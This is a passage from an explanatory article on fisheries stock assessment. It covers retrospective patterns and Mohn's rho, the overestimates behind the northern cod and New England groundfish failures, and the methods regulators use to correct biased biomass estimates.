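Most of the evidence that could settle the matter has to come from outside the model. O'Boyle and colleagues suggested comparing trends in commercial and survey catch rates, comparing a survey's catchability across species and areas, and checking the model's biomass estimate against one calculated directly from the area the survey trawled. They were wary of a popular remedy, assuming that the fishery seldom catches the oldest fish. This assumption can remove a retrospective pattern, but it can also fill the model with old fish that have never appeared in catches or surveys, which the panel called "cryptic" biomass. The panel put the burden of proof on anyone who claims those fish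 exist.

The cause was still unknown a decade later for New England groundfish as a whole. Wiedenmann and Jensen thought the stocks might share a cause, because so many of the assessments had overestimated abundance.

### Northern cod

Northern cod off southern Labrador and Newfoundland once supported the world's largest cod fishery. The stock collapsed in the early 1990s after a series of assessments had overestimated it. The assessments relied partly on commercial catch rates, the amount of fish that boats caught for a given effort, and assumed that these rates rose and fell in proportion to the stock. According to Wiedenmann and Jensen, however, catch rates rose while the stock shrank.

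A research survey trawls at stations chosen to represent the whole area, whereas fishing boats go where the fish are. If the remaining cod gather in fewer places and skippers keep finding them, an hour of fishing yields as much as before even though the stock is much smaller. Catchability doubled once in the worked example, but with commercial catch rates it can keep rising as the stock shrinks, so the overestimate is worst when the fish are scarcest. The inflated estimates led to catch limits that were too high and encouraged the fleet to grow too large, and both contributed to the collapse. Assessments of Atlantic herring in the northwest Atlantic had gone wrong in the same way.

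Scientists still disagree about how much the catch rates mattered. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, Shelton (2005) re-estimated past stock size using only research-vessel surveys. Commercial catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

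At the time, assessment biologists blamed the collapse of northern cod on a rise in natural mortality. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse of northern cod?*, traced that conclusion to an analysis that treated the survey's errors as independent across ages and years, and built a statistical model to test it. One bad survey can miss fish of every age, so an analysis that treats each age as separate evidence could mistake a poor survey for a mass death of fish.

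### Models that let the constants vary

Canada's fisheries department, DFO, has assessed northern cod since 2016 with a state-space model that doesn't require choosing one of these explanations in advance. The model estimates natural and fishing mortality separately for each year and corrects for underreported landings. It also uses decades of tagging data, which can help separate the two kinds of mortality because fishers return tags from the fish they catch. The current version (DFO 2026) adds data on capelin, a small fish that cod eat, to improve predictions of natural mortality.

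Flexible models of this kind often have smaller retrospective patterns. To test whether they also give better estimates, Miller, Britten and colleagues (2026), in *An investigation of factors affecting inferences*, set up 72 versions of a groundfish stock. The versions differed in fishing history, data quality, and whether recruitment fluctuated alone or together with survival, natural mortality, selectivity or catchability. The team simulated 100 datasets from each version and fitted 20 models to each dataset. Many of the models let the wrong thing fluctuate.

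Even the wrong models produced almost no retrospective pattern in SSB, and the typical ρ was close to zero under nearly all conditions. But many terminal-year estimates of SSB were poor when the data were noisy, fishing pressure had never changed, and the model had to estimate natural mortality. Where the estimates were biased, they were usually too high.

The quantities in these simulations fluctuated around a steady average, so the results don't show that a state-space model can cope with a sudden doubling of catchability. Breivik and colleagues simulated a rapid change, in which natural mortality tripled over five years, and their state-space models still had a significant ρ in most runs. Miller and colleagues conclude that a strong retrospective pattern in a real assessment is more likely to come from a rapid shift missing from the model than from a wrong choice about which quantities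 fluctuate at random.

Researchers have made some progress on finding the cause with newer models. Miller's team compared models by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. When only recruitment fluctuated, choosing by AIC gave the right model 94% of the time. For the other stocks, it was reliable when the data were precise or the fluctuations were large. This is better than anything Legault's group had in 2008, but distinguishing between kinds of random fluctuation is a different task from explaining a permanent shift.

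Managers may not always need to know what causes a retrospective pattern. *Factors affecting inferences on natural mortality and associated environmental effects* (2026), a companion study by the same team, found that state-space models struggled to estimate natural mortality year by year but still gave reliable estimates of SSB and fishing mortality in a wide range of conditions. So the added flexibility can reduce the error as well as the pattern. But flexibility tends to lower ρ whether or not the estimates improve, so ρ can't show whether the error has fallen for a particular stock, and a ρ near zero is less reassuring from a flexible model than from a rigid one. The four New England cod assessments used the software that Miller's team tested.

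## How large the revisions have been

New England groundfish have the best-documented revisions. Wiedenmann and Jensen collected the assessments published since 2002 and compared each estimate of terminal-year biomass with the estimate for the same year in the latest assessment that had passed review, usually from 2015. The calculation is the same as for a single peel, except that it uses the published estimate instead of the peel's. The results are revisions across assessments, so "error" here means the difference from the latest estimate, which may itself be wrong.

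The published estimates of biomass were too high 71% of the time and exceeded the latest estimates by 64% on average. Recruitment estimates were too high 60% of the time, and by 59% on average. The assessments of 2002, 2005 and 2008, which managers used to set catch targets from 2004 to 2012, overestimated biomass 78% of the time, with an average error of 82%.

A few very large errors pull these averages up. An estimate can be several hundred percent too high but at most 100% too low. Wiedenmann and Jensen's follow-up report, *Catch Advice Methods for the Northeast Multispecies Fishery*, gives a mean error of 66% and a median of 38%. The median is the better guide to a typical assessment.

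### Fourteen stocks compared

The overall averages, with catches at 71% of target and fishing mortality (F) at 2.5 times its target, conceal wide differences among stocks.

| Stock | Catch as a share of target | F as a multiple of target | Average error in terminal-year biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georges Bank yellowtail flounder | 70% | 5.4 | +213% |
| Witch flounder | 60% | 3.6 | +149% |
| Gulf of Maine cod | 82% | 4.8 | +101% |
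| Southern New England yellowtail flounder | 120% | 4.7 | +93% |
| Cape Cod yellowtail flounder | 86% | 4.5 | +67% |
| American plaice | 53% | 1.0 | +59% |
| Georges Bank cod | 71% | 2.1 | +55% |
| Georges Bank winter flounder | 66% | 1.5 | +53% |
| Georges Bank haddock | 37% | 1.0 | +36% |
| White hake | 71% | 1.4 | +34% |
| Acadian redfish | 34% | 0.3 | −4% |
| Southern New England winter flounder | 62% | 1.1 | −17% |
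| Pollock | 51% | 0.5 | −30% |
| Gulf of Maine haddock | 136% | 0.8 | −34% |

Boats fishing for Georges Bank yellowtail flounder landed 30% less than their target, but fishing mortality was still more than five times what managers intended. The Gulf of Maine haddock fleet exceeded its target catch by 36%, yet fishing mortality stayed below its target because there were more haddock than the assessments had estimated.

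Wiedenmann and Jensen divided each stock's F ratio by its catch ratio to separate scientific error from overfishing by the fleet. If boats take twice their target and F is also twice its target, the result is 1 and the excess catch explains the excess F. The result was above 1 for 11 of the 14 stocks and averaged 3.8. The measure is rough because F doesn't rise in exact proportion to catch, but an average that far above 1 leaves little doubt that the catch targets were too high.

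On average, assessments overestimated biomass for ten of the 14 stocks. That count alone is weak evidence of one-sided revision, because 14 coin tosses would give ten or more heads about 9% of the time. The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence, because the largest average overestimate was off by a factor of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for the largest average underestimate, which was for Gulf of Maine haddock.

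The stocks with upward revisions also differ from one another. Much of pollock's revision came from a technical change between the 2014 and 2015 assessments, when scientists altered how the model calculated its fit to the data and estimated biomass rose by roughly 60% throughout the series. A rise of that size would make a previously accurate estimate look 38% too low, enough to account for pollock's whole average error. Pollock and Gulf of Maine haddock also relied for much of the period on simpler assessments based on survey indices, so their catch limits did not test the age-based models that performed badly elsewhere. Estimates for Southern New England winter flounder ranged from 47% too low to 22% too high, and its catch targets were still too high because fewer young fish arrived than scientists had assumed in their forecasts.

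### From a wrong estimate to a wrong catch target

To set a catch target, scientists project the stock two to five years forward from the terminal year. The projection begins with the starting abundance, which is the estimated number of fish at each age, and also needs assumptions about recruitment, fish weight, selectivity and the catch in the intervening years. An error in any of these could have made the targets too high.

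Wiedenmann and Jensen reran the original projections for nine stocks after each of the three main rounds of assessments, using two versions of the Gulf of Maine cod assessment, for a total of 30 cases. In each case they replaced one input at a time with its latest estimate and recalculated the catch target. Correcting the starting abundance brought the target closest to the right catch in 73% of cases. Correcting recruitment did so in 13%, as did correcting fish weight, and neither of the other two inputs did so in any case.

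After the 2005 assessment of Georges Bank yellowtail flounder, the target catch was 8.3 times the catch that would have achieved the intended fishing mortality (F). Correcting the starting abundance would have reduced that ratio to 1.1. For witch flounder after the 2002 assessment, the same correction would have reduced the ratio from 7.6 to 1.6.

Correcting the abundance estimate didn't always make the target more accurate. After the 2002 assessment of Southern New England yellowtail flounder, the target was 3.4 times what it should have been. Correcting abundance barely changed that ratio, but correcting recruitment reduced it to 1.2. Recruitment since 2004 had fallen below its earlier average for ten stocks, and to less than half that average for six. For Southern New England winter flounder after 2008, the original target was only 6% too high. Using the correct abundance would have made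 it 97% too high, because underestimating the stock had offset other errors in the projection.

Wiedenmann and Jensen found no significant difference in accuracy between targets based on two-year-old data and targets based on five-year-old data. Georges Bank yellowtail flounder had a new assessment every year but the largest errors of all. Frequent updates shorten the projection, but they don't help much if each new assessment repeats the overestimate.

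### What the overestimates cost

To estimate the losses, Wiedenmann and Jensen projected the same nine stocks forward from 2004, assuming fishing mortality (F) had met its target every year. All nine would have ended the period with more biomass than they actually did. Witch flounder, American plaice and Southern New England yellowtail flounder would have recovered to their target sizes, and both cod stocks and the other two yellowtail stocks would have been much larger.

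The fleet would have lost income at first. In 2004, the total catch would have been 45% lower and worth $54 million less at the dock (in 2005 dollars). The difference would have disappeared by 2007, and by 2014 catches would have been 120% higher and worth an extra $87 million a year. The gain over the whole period would have been $126 million.

Most of that gain comes from Georges Bank haddock, without which it shrinks to $40 million. Boats had averaged only 37% of their target catch of that haddock, so some of the missing revenue probably reflects fish they were already free to catch. The calculation also assumes that more spawning fish would have produced more young. If warmer water or some other outside change was holding recruitment down, the stocks might have gained less. The evidence that overestimates slowed the recovery of these stocks is therefore stronger than the evidence for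 any single figure for lost revenue.

### Why ρ did not predict the revisions

Wiedenmann and Jensen found almost no relation between an assessment's Mohn's rho (ρ) and the later revision of its terminal-year biomass, so ρ would be of little use to managers in predicting how far a new estimate was likely to fall. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in the revisions (R² = 0.03), and even that depended largely on one assessment of Georges Bank yellowtail flounder with a ρ of about 2. The margin of error that the assessments reported for their own biomass estimates explained even less of the variation (R² = 0.002).

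Two assessments show how much ρ could differ from the size of the overestimate. The 2008 assessment of Gulf of Maine cod had a ρ of 0.2, at the edge of the usual bounds, but overestimated biomass by 293%. The 2002 assessment of Southern New England yellowtail flounder had a ρ of 1.02 but overestimated biomass by only 22%. Dividing each estimate by 1 + ρ would have left the cod estimate 228% too high and made the flounder estimate 40% too low.

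The largest difference between the 2008 and 2012 cod assessments was in the 2005 year class, which the first put at nearly 24 million one-year-old fish and the second at 9 million. The peels gave little warning of this because most of those behind the 2008 value of ρ ended before these fish were old enough to appear in any data, and the full model contained the same inflated estimate. By 2012 scientists had also revised the catch records, fish weights and survey indices, and together these changes lowered the estimates for 1993 to 2005 by 17% to 37%. The peels could not have shown the effect of these changes because they all used the old figures.

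The size of the cod error also depends on which model of the stock is used as the benchmark. Review panels had accepted two, one with constant natural mortality and one in which natural mortality doubled to 0.4. The 293% figure comes from the constant-mortality model. None of the stock's past assessments was more than 192% too high when measured against the other model.

ρ may still be informative despite the weak correlation. The sample was small, and for some of the older assessments Wiedenmann and Jensen had to calculate ρ from points on a graph. Noise in either quantity makes any real relationship look weaker. A positive ρ usually accompanied an overestimate, but most of these assessments were overestimates anyway, so this is only weak evidence that ρ can predict the direction of the error.

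Simulations, in which the true values are known, give similar results. Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues found no relation between ρ and the true bias across several kinds of fish. Mazur, Cadrin and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Summary of Evaluation of Alternative Harvest Control Rules*, simulated a stock like Gulf of Maine cod whose assessment did not account for a rise in natural mortality or the harm warming did to recruitment. The assessment overestimated SSB at first and underestimated it by the end, but ρ for SSB stayed positive throughout, so a manager who relied on ρ would eventually have corrected the estimates in the wrong direction.

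Wiedenmann and Jensen also cite a more favourable result from Miller and Legault's simulations of yellowtail flounder, where the true bias generally fell within the confidence bounds of ρ. Those simulations covered only one cause of error, a mistaken natural mortality rate. So ρ may indicate the size of the error when the cause is simple and the model stays the same. But in New England, assessors didn't know the cause and kept changing the models.

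### The US West Coast

Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, compared successive assessments of 17 stocks off the US West Coast. They used only full assessments, in which scientists may change the model, and left out routine updates. For each stock and year, they averaged all the available estimates on a logarithmic scale and measured how far each one was from that average.

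The typical spread among assessments was 37%, about twice the 18% margin of error reported in the latest assessments. Pacific whiting had good data, but 15 assessments over 18 years produced estimates of its 1985 spawning biomass ranging from 1.2 million to 5.9 million tonnes. Shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had a stated margin of only 9%, tied for the smallest in the group, but by far the largest disagreement among assessments. The disagreement came mostly from new information about which sizes of fish the gear caught. A model's margin of error covers random error in the data but not the chance that the next team will choose a different model.

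Wiedenmann and Jensen note that this work identified no frequent over- or underestimation on the West Coast, but it was not designed to find any. It measured deviations from an average, which always balance around zero, even if each new assessment is lower than the last. Suppose three successive assessments put a stock at 120, 100 and 83 tonnes. One is above their average, one is close to it and one is below, just as they would be if the estimates had risen from 83 to 120. Ralston and colleagues also measured differences from the latest assessment, but they squared them, which removes the sign. Their results show that large revisions happen outside New England, but not whether estimates tend to be revised up or down.

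### Stocks worldwide

*Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of the direction of revisions. It used 986 assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries, to compare 756 terminal-year estimates of depletion with the latest estimates for the same years. Depletion here means spawning biomass as a share of the highest level in the stock's history.

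The older assessments had been too optimistic for 66% of stocks and too pessimistic for 33%. On average they were 11.5% too high, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 11.5% is a geometric average, in which an estimate twice the later value and an estimate half the later value cancel out. Wiedenmann and Jensen used an ordinary average, in which the same two errors count as +100% and −50% and produce an apparent overestimate of 25%. Part of the gap between 11.5% worldwide and 64% in New England therefore comes from the different averaging methods. New England still looks unusual by its median, which is 38%.

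Individual revisions were much larger than the average bias. Two assessments of the same stock typically differed by a factor of 1.4 in their estimates for the same year. About 17% of the earlier depletion estimates were more than 1.5 times the latest value, and 8.5% were more than double.

Edgar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the revisions to estimate their size after 14 years of hindsight, and found a sharp difference between healthy and depleted stocks. The original estimate would be twice the later one for a stock at a tenth of its historical peak, but about 19% too low for a stock at its peak. Older assessments of overfished stocks also tended to show an upturn in their last two years that later assessments removed. Edgar and colleagues call these "phantom recoveries". They arise because the overestimate is concentrated in the latest years, so a flat stock appears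 to be growing.

Some of this difference would appear even if all the errors were random, because Edgar and colleagues sorted the stocks by their latest estimates. Suppose many stocks are truly at 40% of their peak, and each assessment puts half of them at 30% and half at 50% by chance. Stocks at 30% in the latest assessment count as overfished, and their earlier estimates, which averaged 40%, look a third too high. Stocks at 50% count as sustainable, and their earlier estimates, which also averaged 40%, look a fifth too low. The effect grows with the time between assessments, since two assessments a year apart share most of their data and therefore most of their errors.

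Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis using each stock's status five years before the end of the series, but that status came from the same latest assessment. The sorting may therefore explain part of the doubling for collapsed stocks. The same doubt applies to their estimate that 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, rather than the 13 that current assessments indicate, because the estimate assumes that each stock's past revisions will continue. The average of 11.5% doesn't depend on the sorting.

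In a news report that Saving Seafood (2024) republished, Steven Cadrin, a stock assessment scientist and one of Mazur's co-authors, called Edgar and colleagues' findings "invalid", partly because the study used the latest assessments as the standard of accuracy. He said newer assessments may be just as prone to error. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, said many managers already look back at past estimates and correct for a tendency to over- or undercount.

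Cadrin is right to warn against reading the revisions as errors from the truth. But if the newer estimates were as noisy as the older ones and differed in no other way, the revisions would go up about as often as down. A two-to-one imbalance means that assessments have changed systematically, whether the older or the newer ones are closer to the truth. In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Froese and Pauly (2024) take the findings as evidence that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how fast they recover, which is a stronger conclusion than the revisions alone can support.

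The New England results have the same weakness. Wiedenmann and Jensen point out that many of their benchmark assessments had strong retrospective patterns, so later assessments could lower the benchmarks and make the past overestimates look larger. For Georges Bank yellowtail flounder, however, a different family of models estimated biomass since 1995 at two to six times the level in the age-based models. If scientists had adopted one of those models, the stock with the largest overestimate would instead appear to have been underestimated. Wiedenmann and Jensen thought the higher estimates were unlikely to be right, because biomass calculated directly from the surveys was closer to the age-based estimates.

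Estimates for assessed stocks therefore tend to be revised downward, modestly overall and strongly in New England. The tendency may also be stronger among depleted stocks, though the sorting problem makes it hard to say how much stronger. The worldwide sample consists mostly of well-studied fisheries in rich countries, and Hilborn estimates that about half of the world's fish stocks have no assessment. Even a stock with a history of overestimates can be revised upward. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* describes a recent upward adjustment of estimated SSB for northern cod. A manager outside New England who lowered every new estimate by a tenth would roughly offset the average revision, but the next assessment would still typically differ by about 40% in either direction.

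## How fishery regulators correct a known pattern

Managers who know that an assessment has a retrospective pattern can correct the estimate, change the model, leave a wider margin below the overfishing limit, or stop using the assessment. Each choice depends on a different guess about whether the pattern will continue.

### Dividing by 1 + ρ

In the rho adjustment, scientists correct the terminal-year estimate by dividing it by 1 + ρ. At ρ = 0.20, an SSB of 60,000 tonnes becomes 50,000. Subtracting 20% would give 48,000 tonnes, which is too low, because ρ is the excess as a share of the later estimate, and 60,000 is 20% more than 50,000. Fishing mortality (F) has its own ρ, which is usually negative, so the division usually raises F. At ρ = −0.17, an F of 0.25 becomes 0.30.

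According to the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, the Northeast Fisheries Science Center applies the adjustment to SSB and F in the terminal year to judge whether a stock is overfished or undergoing overfishing. To set catch limits, the center adjusts the number of fish at each age in the following year, where the projections begin.

The first of these can change a stock's legal status. If managers class the stock in the example as overfished below 55,000 tonnes, the adjustment moves it from above that threshold to below it. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Terms of Reference* (2019), a memo from the council's scientific committee, reports that white hake went from "not overfished" to "overfished", right at the threshold, in an assessment that needed a downward adjustment.

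For the projections, scientists can use the ρ for SSB to adjust the number of fish at every age, or they can calculate a separate ρ for each age. Separate values can account for a model that has overestimated the youngest fish most and the oldest not at all.

| Age | Estimated fish (thousands) | Divided by 1.20 at every age | ρ for that age | Divided by 1 + that age's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,000 | 7,500 | 0.50 | 6,000 |
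| 3 | 4,000 | 3,333 | 0.25 | 3,200 |
| 4 and over | 3,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 3,000 |

The single ρ leaves the estimate of older fish half a million too low and the estimate of two-year-olds 1.5 million too high. A fleet that catches mainly older fish would get a catch limit that is too low at first and too high once the two-year-olds have grown. A separate ρ for each age avoids this, but is likely to be noisier than one for the whole stock.

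Either way, the adjustment uses the average of past revisions as a forecast of the next one. Whether that helps depends on the cause of the pattern. In the earlier example of a survey whose catchability doubled, ρ was 0.65 in 2025, so the adjustment lowers the estimated stock from 125 tonnes to 76. Managers wanted a catch limit of a quarter of the stock, so the limit falls from 31 tonnes to 19.

| What changed | True stock in 2025 (tonnes) | Error in the adjusted estimate | Share caught under the original limit | Share caught under the adjusted limit |
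|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey catchability doubled | 63 | 21% too high | 50% | 30% |
| Half of the catch goes unreported | 125 | 39% too low | 50% | 30% |
| Natural deaths rose to equal the catch | 125 | 39% too low | 25% | 15% |

If catchability doubled, the adjustment removes most of the error. If boats hide half their catch, the adjustment makes a correct estimate wrong but still brings the fleet closer to the target, because a catch limit that is too low offsets the unreported catch. If natural deaths rose, the adjustment moves the fleet away from the target, though managers might accept that for a stock that is dying off faster.

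The adjustment changes only one point in the series, and *Rose vs. Rho* lists the resulting break as one of its drawbacks. If SSB was 61,000 tonnes the year before, the adjusted series drops to 50,000 in one year, a fall that nobody thinks took place. The projection then starts from 50,000 tonnes and uses the model's usual assumptions, as if whatever caused the pattern had stopped. The New England Fishery Management Council's committee raised this problem in 2019 for American plaice. It suggested adjusting every projected year instead, which would make the projected catches fall faster.

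### The 90% trigger

According to Legault and colleagues, scientists in the US Northeast use the ρ-adjusted values only when the adjusted SSB or F falls outside the 90% confidence interval of the unadjusted estimate. They class such a pattern as strong. Suppose the SSB estimate is 60,000 tonnes before adjustment and 50,000 after. Scientists would use 50,000 if the confidence interval ran from 52,000 to 69,000, but would keep 60,000 if it ran from 48,000 to 75,000.

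The argument for this test is that the projections already include the uncertainty in the model's interval but not the retrospective pattern. A pattern that fits inside the interval is small compared with the uncertainty managers already see.

As a result, a less precise assessment can have a larger retrospective pattern without triggering a correction. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and the standard error is 10%, the ρ for SSB has to exceed about 0.18 to trigger one. At 20% it has to exceed 0.39, and at 30% it has to exceed 0.64. Underestimating the standard error therefore makes a correction easier to trigger.

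The result can also depend on how scientists calculate the interval. Some methods are based only on how well the model fits the data, while others also vary inputs that the model treats as fixed, such as natural mortality, so an adjusted value can be outside one interval and inside the other. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission tells its scientists to use the method that feeds into the projections and the judgement of stock status.

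A small difference in the interval's lower limit can change the estimate by 10,000 tonnes. The estimate drops from 60,000 to 50,000 tonnes if the limit is 50,100, but stays at 60,000 if the limit is 49,900.

### The Atlantic States commission's five questions

The commission's Species B shows how two sets of guidance can give opposite advice about one stock. Its ρ for SSB is 0.22, within the suggested bounds for a short-lived fish, which argues against an adjustment. But its adjusted values are outside the 90% interval, which is enough to require one under the Northeast Center's rule. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's decision tree uses both tests and adds further questions for stocks that don't fail both:

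1. Is ρ outside the suggested bounds, and is the adjusted value outside the 90% interval of the unadjusted estimate? If both are, the pattern is major and the scientists apply the adjustment.
2. Are most of the recent peels outside the full model's confidence interval, or is the previous assessment's terminal-year estimate outside the current interval for that year? "Most" means two of the last three peels for a short-lived species and three of the last five for a long-lived one. If nothing has failed a test by this point, no adjustment is necessary.
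3. Is the pattern in the worrying direction, with a positive ρ for biomass and a negative ρ for F? If not, an adjustment may be unnecessary, and the scientists use their discretion.
4. Is there further reason for concern in the fish's life history, the model's treatment of uncertainty or the risk of overfishing? If not, the tree recommends an adjustment but lets the scientists decide otherwise.
5. Would the adjustment change the stock's status, and would the new status conflict with other evidence? If the status stays the same, or other evidence supports the change, the scientists apply the adjustment.

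Scientists who use their discretion have to justify the decision in the assessment report. The commission works through the decision tree for two species that it doesn't name.

| Question | Species A (lives about 30 years) | Species B (lives 9 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of the pattern | Passes both tests | Adjusted values outside the 90% interval |
| 2. Peels and previous assessment | Previous SSB estimate just outside the interval | All SSB and F estimates inside |
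| 3. Worrying direction? | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Further concerns? | No | Yes |
| 5. Change of status? | Not reached | No |
| Result | Adjustment recommended, scientists may decide otherwise | Apply the adjustment |

Species A and Species B differ on the fourth question. Boats catch Species A mainly at older ages, which the assessment estimates more reliably, so a mistake about the latest young fish matters little in the short term. The fishery for Species B depends on young fish, an age group its previous assessment overestimated, so a limit based on the new estimates could push F above its target for several years.

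Evidence that natural mortality, survey catchability or unreported catch has changed also supports an adjustment at this stage, because it makes the pattern more likely to continue. But a pattern can continue for years while moving the estimates away from the truth, as in two of the three cases in the table of causes above.

Under the third question, overestimated biomass is a greater concern than underestimated biomass. An overestimate leads to overfishing, which can take years to repair, while an underestimate mostly means the fleet loses some catch. This approach tends to produce low catch limits. If the ρ values of many stocks were due to chance, positive about as often as negative, lowering the limits only for stocks with positive values would reduce the total catch for no good reason.

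This preference doesn't apply to the largest patterns. A long-lived stock with a ρ of −0.30 and an adjusted value outside the 90% interval fails both parts of the first question, so the scientists raise its estimate without asking about direction.

Upward adjustments can be very large. ICES's *Southern Hake Retrospective Analysis* (2020) reports that ρ for the SSB of a hake stock off Spain and Portugal was −0.28 in the 2017 assessment, then −0.30, −0.45 and −0.56 in the next three. Dividing by 1 + ρ would have multiplied the 2017 estimate by 1.39 and the 2020 estimate by 2.27. The adjustment doubles an estimate when ρ is −0.50 but doesn't halve one until ρ reaches 1, and the multiplier grows without limit as ρ approaches −1.

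The hake scientists thought the most probable cause of the pattern was underestimated catch after 2010. In simulations by Legault's working group, however, missing recent catch produced revisions in the opposite direction. It would be risky to double a catch limit based on a pattern whose cause is this uncertain.

### The ICES approach

ICES's *Report from the Annual Meeting of Expert Group Chairs (WGCHAIRS)* (2020) summarises the results of a workshop on forecasts from biased assessments, which ICES held at Woods Hole in November 2019. More than 20% of the stocks in ICES categories 1 and 2, which have the fullest assessments, had retrospective patterns. The workshop found no general solution but made progress on a checklist and a decision tree, which ICES then told its assessment groups to use.

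The workshop gave priority to whether a pattern is consistent. Scientists should treat a large ρ that comes from one outlying peel differently from a series of peels that all err in one direction, and should weigh ρ alongside other diagnostics when they decide whether managers can use an assessment. A strong and consistent pattern can justify either adjusting the catch advice or downgrading the assessment to a lower category, where simpler methods are used to set the catch limit.

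The assessment models for cod, haddock and saithe around the Faroe Islands had poor retrospective patterns, so Hedeholm, Vang and colleagues (2022), in *Interbenchmark protocol on Faroese demersal stocks (IBPFAR 2022)*, first tried to repair the models. Adding the ages of fish caught in the current, incomplete year improved the patterns but did not remove them, and fixing other faults in the assessments improved them further. The team recommended using the repaired models but also prepared a data-limited method for each stock. If the peels again went outside the full model's 95% interval and ρ went outside the ICES guidelines, the catch advice would come from the data-limited method instead.

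Both this rule and the Northeast Center's trigger compare the pattern with a confidence interval. After a bad result, New England assessors usually keep the model and correct its estimate, while assessors of the Faroese stocks set the model aside, which avoids assuming that the next revision will match the last five.

Assessors also repaired the assessment for western Baltic cod, after an ICES group rejected the 2021 version because of a very large retrospective pattern. In the review that ICES describes, they let fishing mortality vary independently between age groups. They also scaled the last year's catch estimate down to a tenth, because Covid disruptions might have affected the sampling of ages. The external reviewers accepted the changes.

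Later guidance has focused on diagnosis. At its 2024 meeting, a methods group at ICES presented a new way to estimate the uncertainty of ρ and produced a first reference document on the diagnostics that assessors should routinely report. Better error margins would help scientists distinguish a consistent pattern from chance, but wouldn't settle how to respond to it.

### Using several models

Legault's alternative to the rho adjustment, which *Rose vs. Rho* calls the Rose approach, removes the pattern from the models. Scientists build several versions of an assessment, changing the catch history in one, natural mortality in another and perhaps survey catchability in a third, until each version has little or no pattern. They then average the results to judge the stock and set the catch limit.

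Using the Rose approach means assuming that the models now contain the cause of the pattern, or something that behaves like it, so the pattern will stop. Nobody has to know which version is right. If one version estimates the stock at 40,000 tonnes and another at 60,000, managers work with the average of 50,000 and have some idea of the range. The average can still be wrong if all the versions miss the real cause, or if one version is right and the others pull the average away from it.

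Rose takes much longer than Rho. Legault compared the catch advice and stock status from the two approaches in four examples whose patterns differed in strength and direction. Legault prefers Rose where assessors have plenty of time and expertise, and Rho otherwise, and suggests that managers who use Rho should consider changing their control rule or risk buffer to allow for the difference between the two sets of results. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission regards Rose as a possible alternative but notes that it requires a lot of expert judgement and had not been tested by simulation.

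The New England Fishery Management Council's scientific committee used a simpler form of averaging for the two accepted models of Gulf of Maine cod. It applied the rho adjustment only to the model with constant natural mortality. At 75% of F_MSY, that model gave a catch of 526 tonnes and the model with rising natural mortality gave 577 tonnes. A majority of the committee recommended the average, 552 tonnes, for each year from 2020 to 2022.

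The average combines two opposing views of the pattern: that the constant-mortality model is missing something that will keep distorting its estimates and so needs an adjustment, or that rising natural mortality explains the pattern and the model that includes it needs none. The two answers were only 10% apart, so the choice between them hardly affected the catch limit. The disagreement about the state of the stock was more serious. The projections showed no recovery to the target even without fishing, and a minority of the committee argued that the control rule therefore allowed only incidental catch. The minority recommended 450 tonnes, the estimated bycatch and discards for the 2018 fishing year.

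### Holding the catch constant

An uncertainty buffer sets the catch limit further below the overfishing limit without changing the estimate. New England's standard rule does this by using 75% of F_MSY, and managers can add a further margin for stocks with a bad record. In 2019 the New England Fishery Management Council's committee added one, on top of the rho adjustment, by projecting each stock's annual catch for three years and recommending the lowest figure for all three.

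| Stock | Acceptable catch each year (tonnes) | Overfishing limit, 2020 | Overfishing limit, 2022 | Gap in 2020 | Gap in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern New England yellowtail flounder | 22 | 31 | 184 | 29% | 88% |
| Gulf of Maine cod | 552 | 724 | 1,150 | 24% | 52% |
| American plaice | 2,825 | 4,084 | 3,753 | 31% | 25% |
| Georges Bank haddock | 88,856 | 184,822 | 129,580 | 52% | 31% |

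The model predicted growth for the yellowtail and the cod. Holding the catch at the first year's level keeps the fleet from catching more fish on the basis of growth that is only forecast. The gap between this catch and the one the forecast would allow widens as the forecast gets less certain, which the committee gave as a reason for the method.

The gap narrows for plaice and haddock because their projected catches were falling and the 2022 catch was the lowest. The extra margin comes in the first two years, and by 2022 little remains beyond the usual reduction. The committee gave other reasons for using the 2022 figure throughout. It was a rough substitute for adjusting every projected year, which would have made the later catches lower than the standard projection, and a constant catch suited the industry.

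Georges Bank haddock shows why the committee wanted something beyond the rho adjustment. Earlier projections would have led to overfishing even with the adjustment, largely because haddock of a given age had been getting smaller and the projections assumed they wouldn't. The adjustment divides the number of fish by 1 + ρ but doesn't correct their weight. Some members, though, thought a fixed catch might be too cautious for such a large stock.

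Regulators can use a buffer without assuming that the pattern will continue at the same size, or at all. But a buffer only makes sense as protection against overestimates, and the fleet loses catch whether or not the next revision is downward. The committee accepted that loss even for Gulf of Maine haddock, whose ρ implied an upward adjustment. Members recognised that underestimating the stock might not pose an immediate risk of overfishing, but they still chose the constant catch because the pattern was large.

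The committee wanted the council to add the constant-catch method to its control rule once the method had been tested by simulation. The existing rule dates from 2010, and GMRI's *Evaluating Alternative Harvest Control Rules for New England Groundfish* notes that nobody had tested the rule by simulation when the council began to review it. The rule's 75% default has no term for ρ, so any correction for a retrospective pattern has to come from the assessment or the committee's judgement.

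### Rejecting the assessment

Review panels can also reject a model as too unstable for managers to use. The US Northeast has no formal limit on ρ for rejecting a model, but Legault and colleagues report that large positive values for SSB, especially in several assessments in a row, were a major factor in rejecting the models for four stocks: Atlantic mackerel, Georges Bank cod, Georges Bank yellowtail flounder and witch flounder. Scientists in the region must now prepare a back-up method for every age-based assessment, simple enough to need only minor review if the panel rejects the main model.

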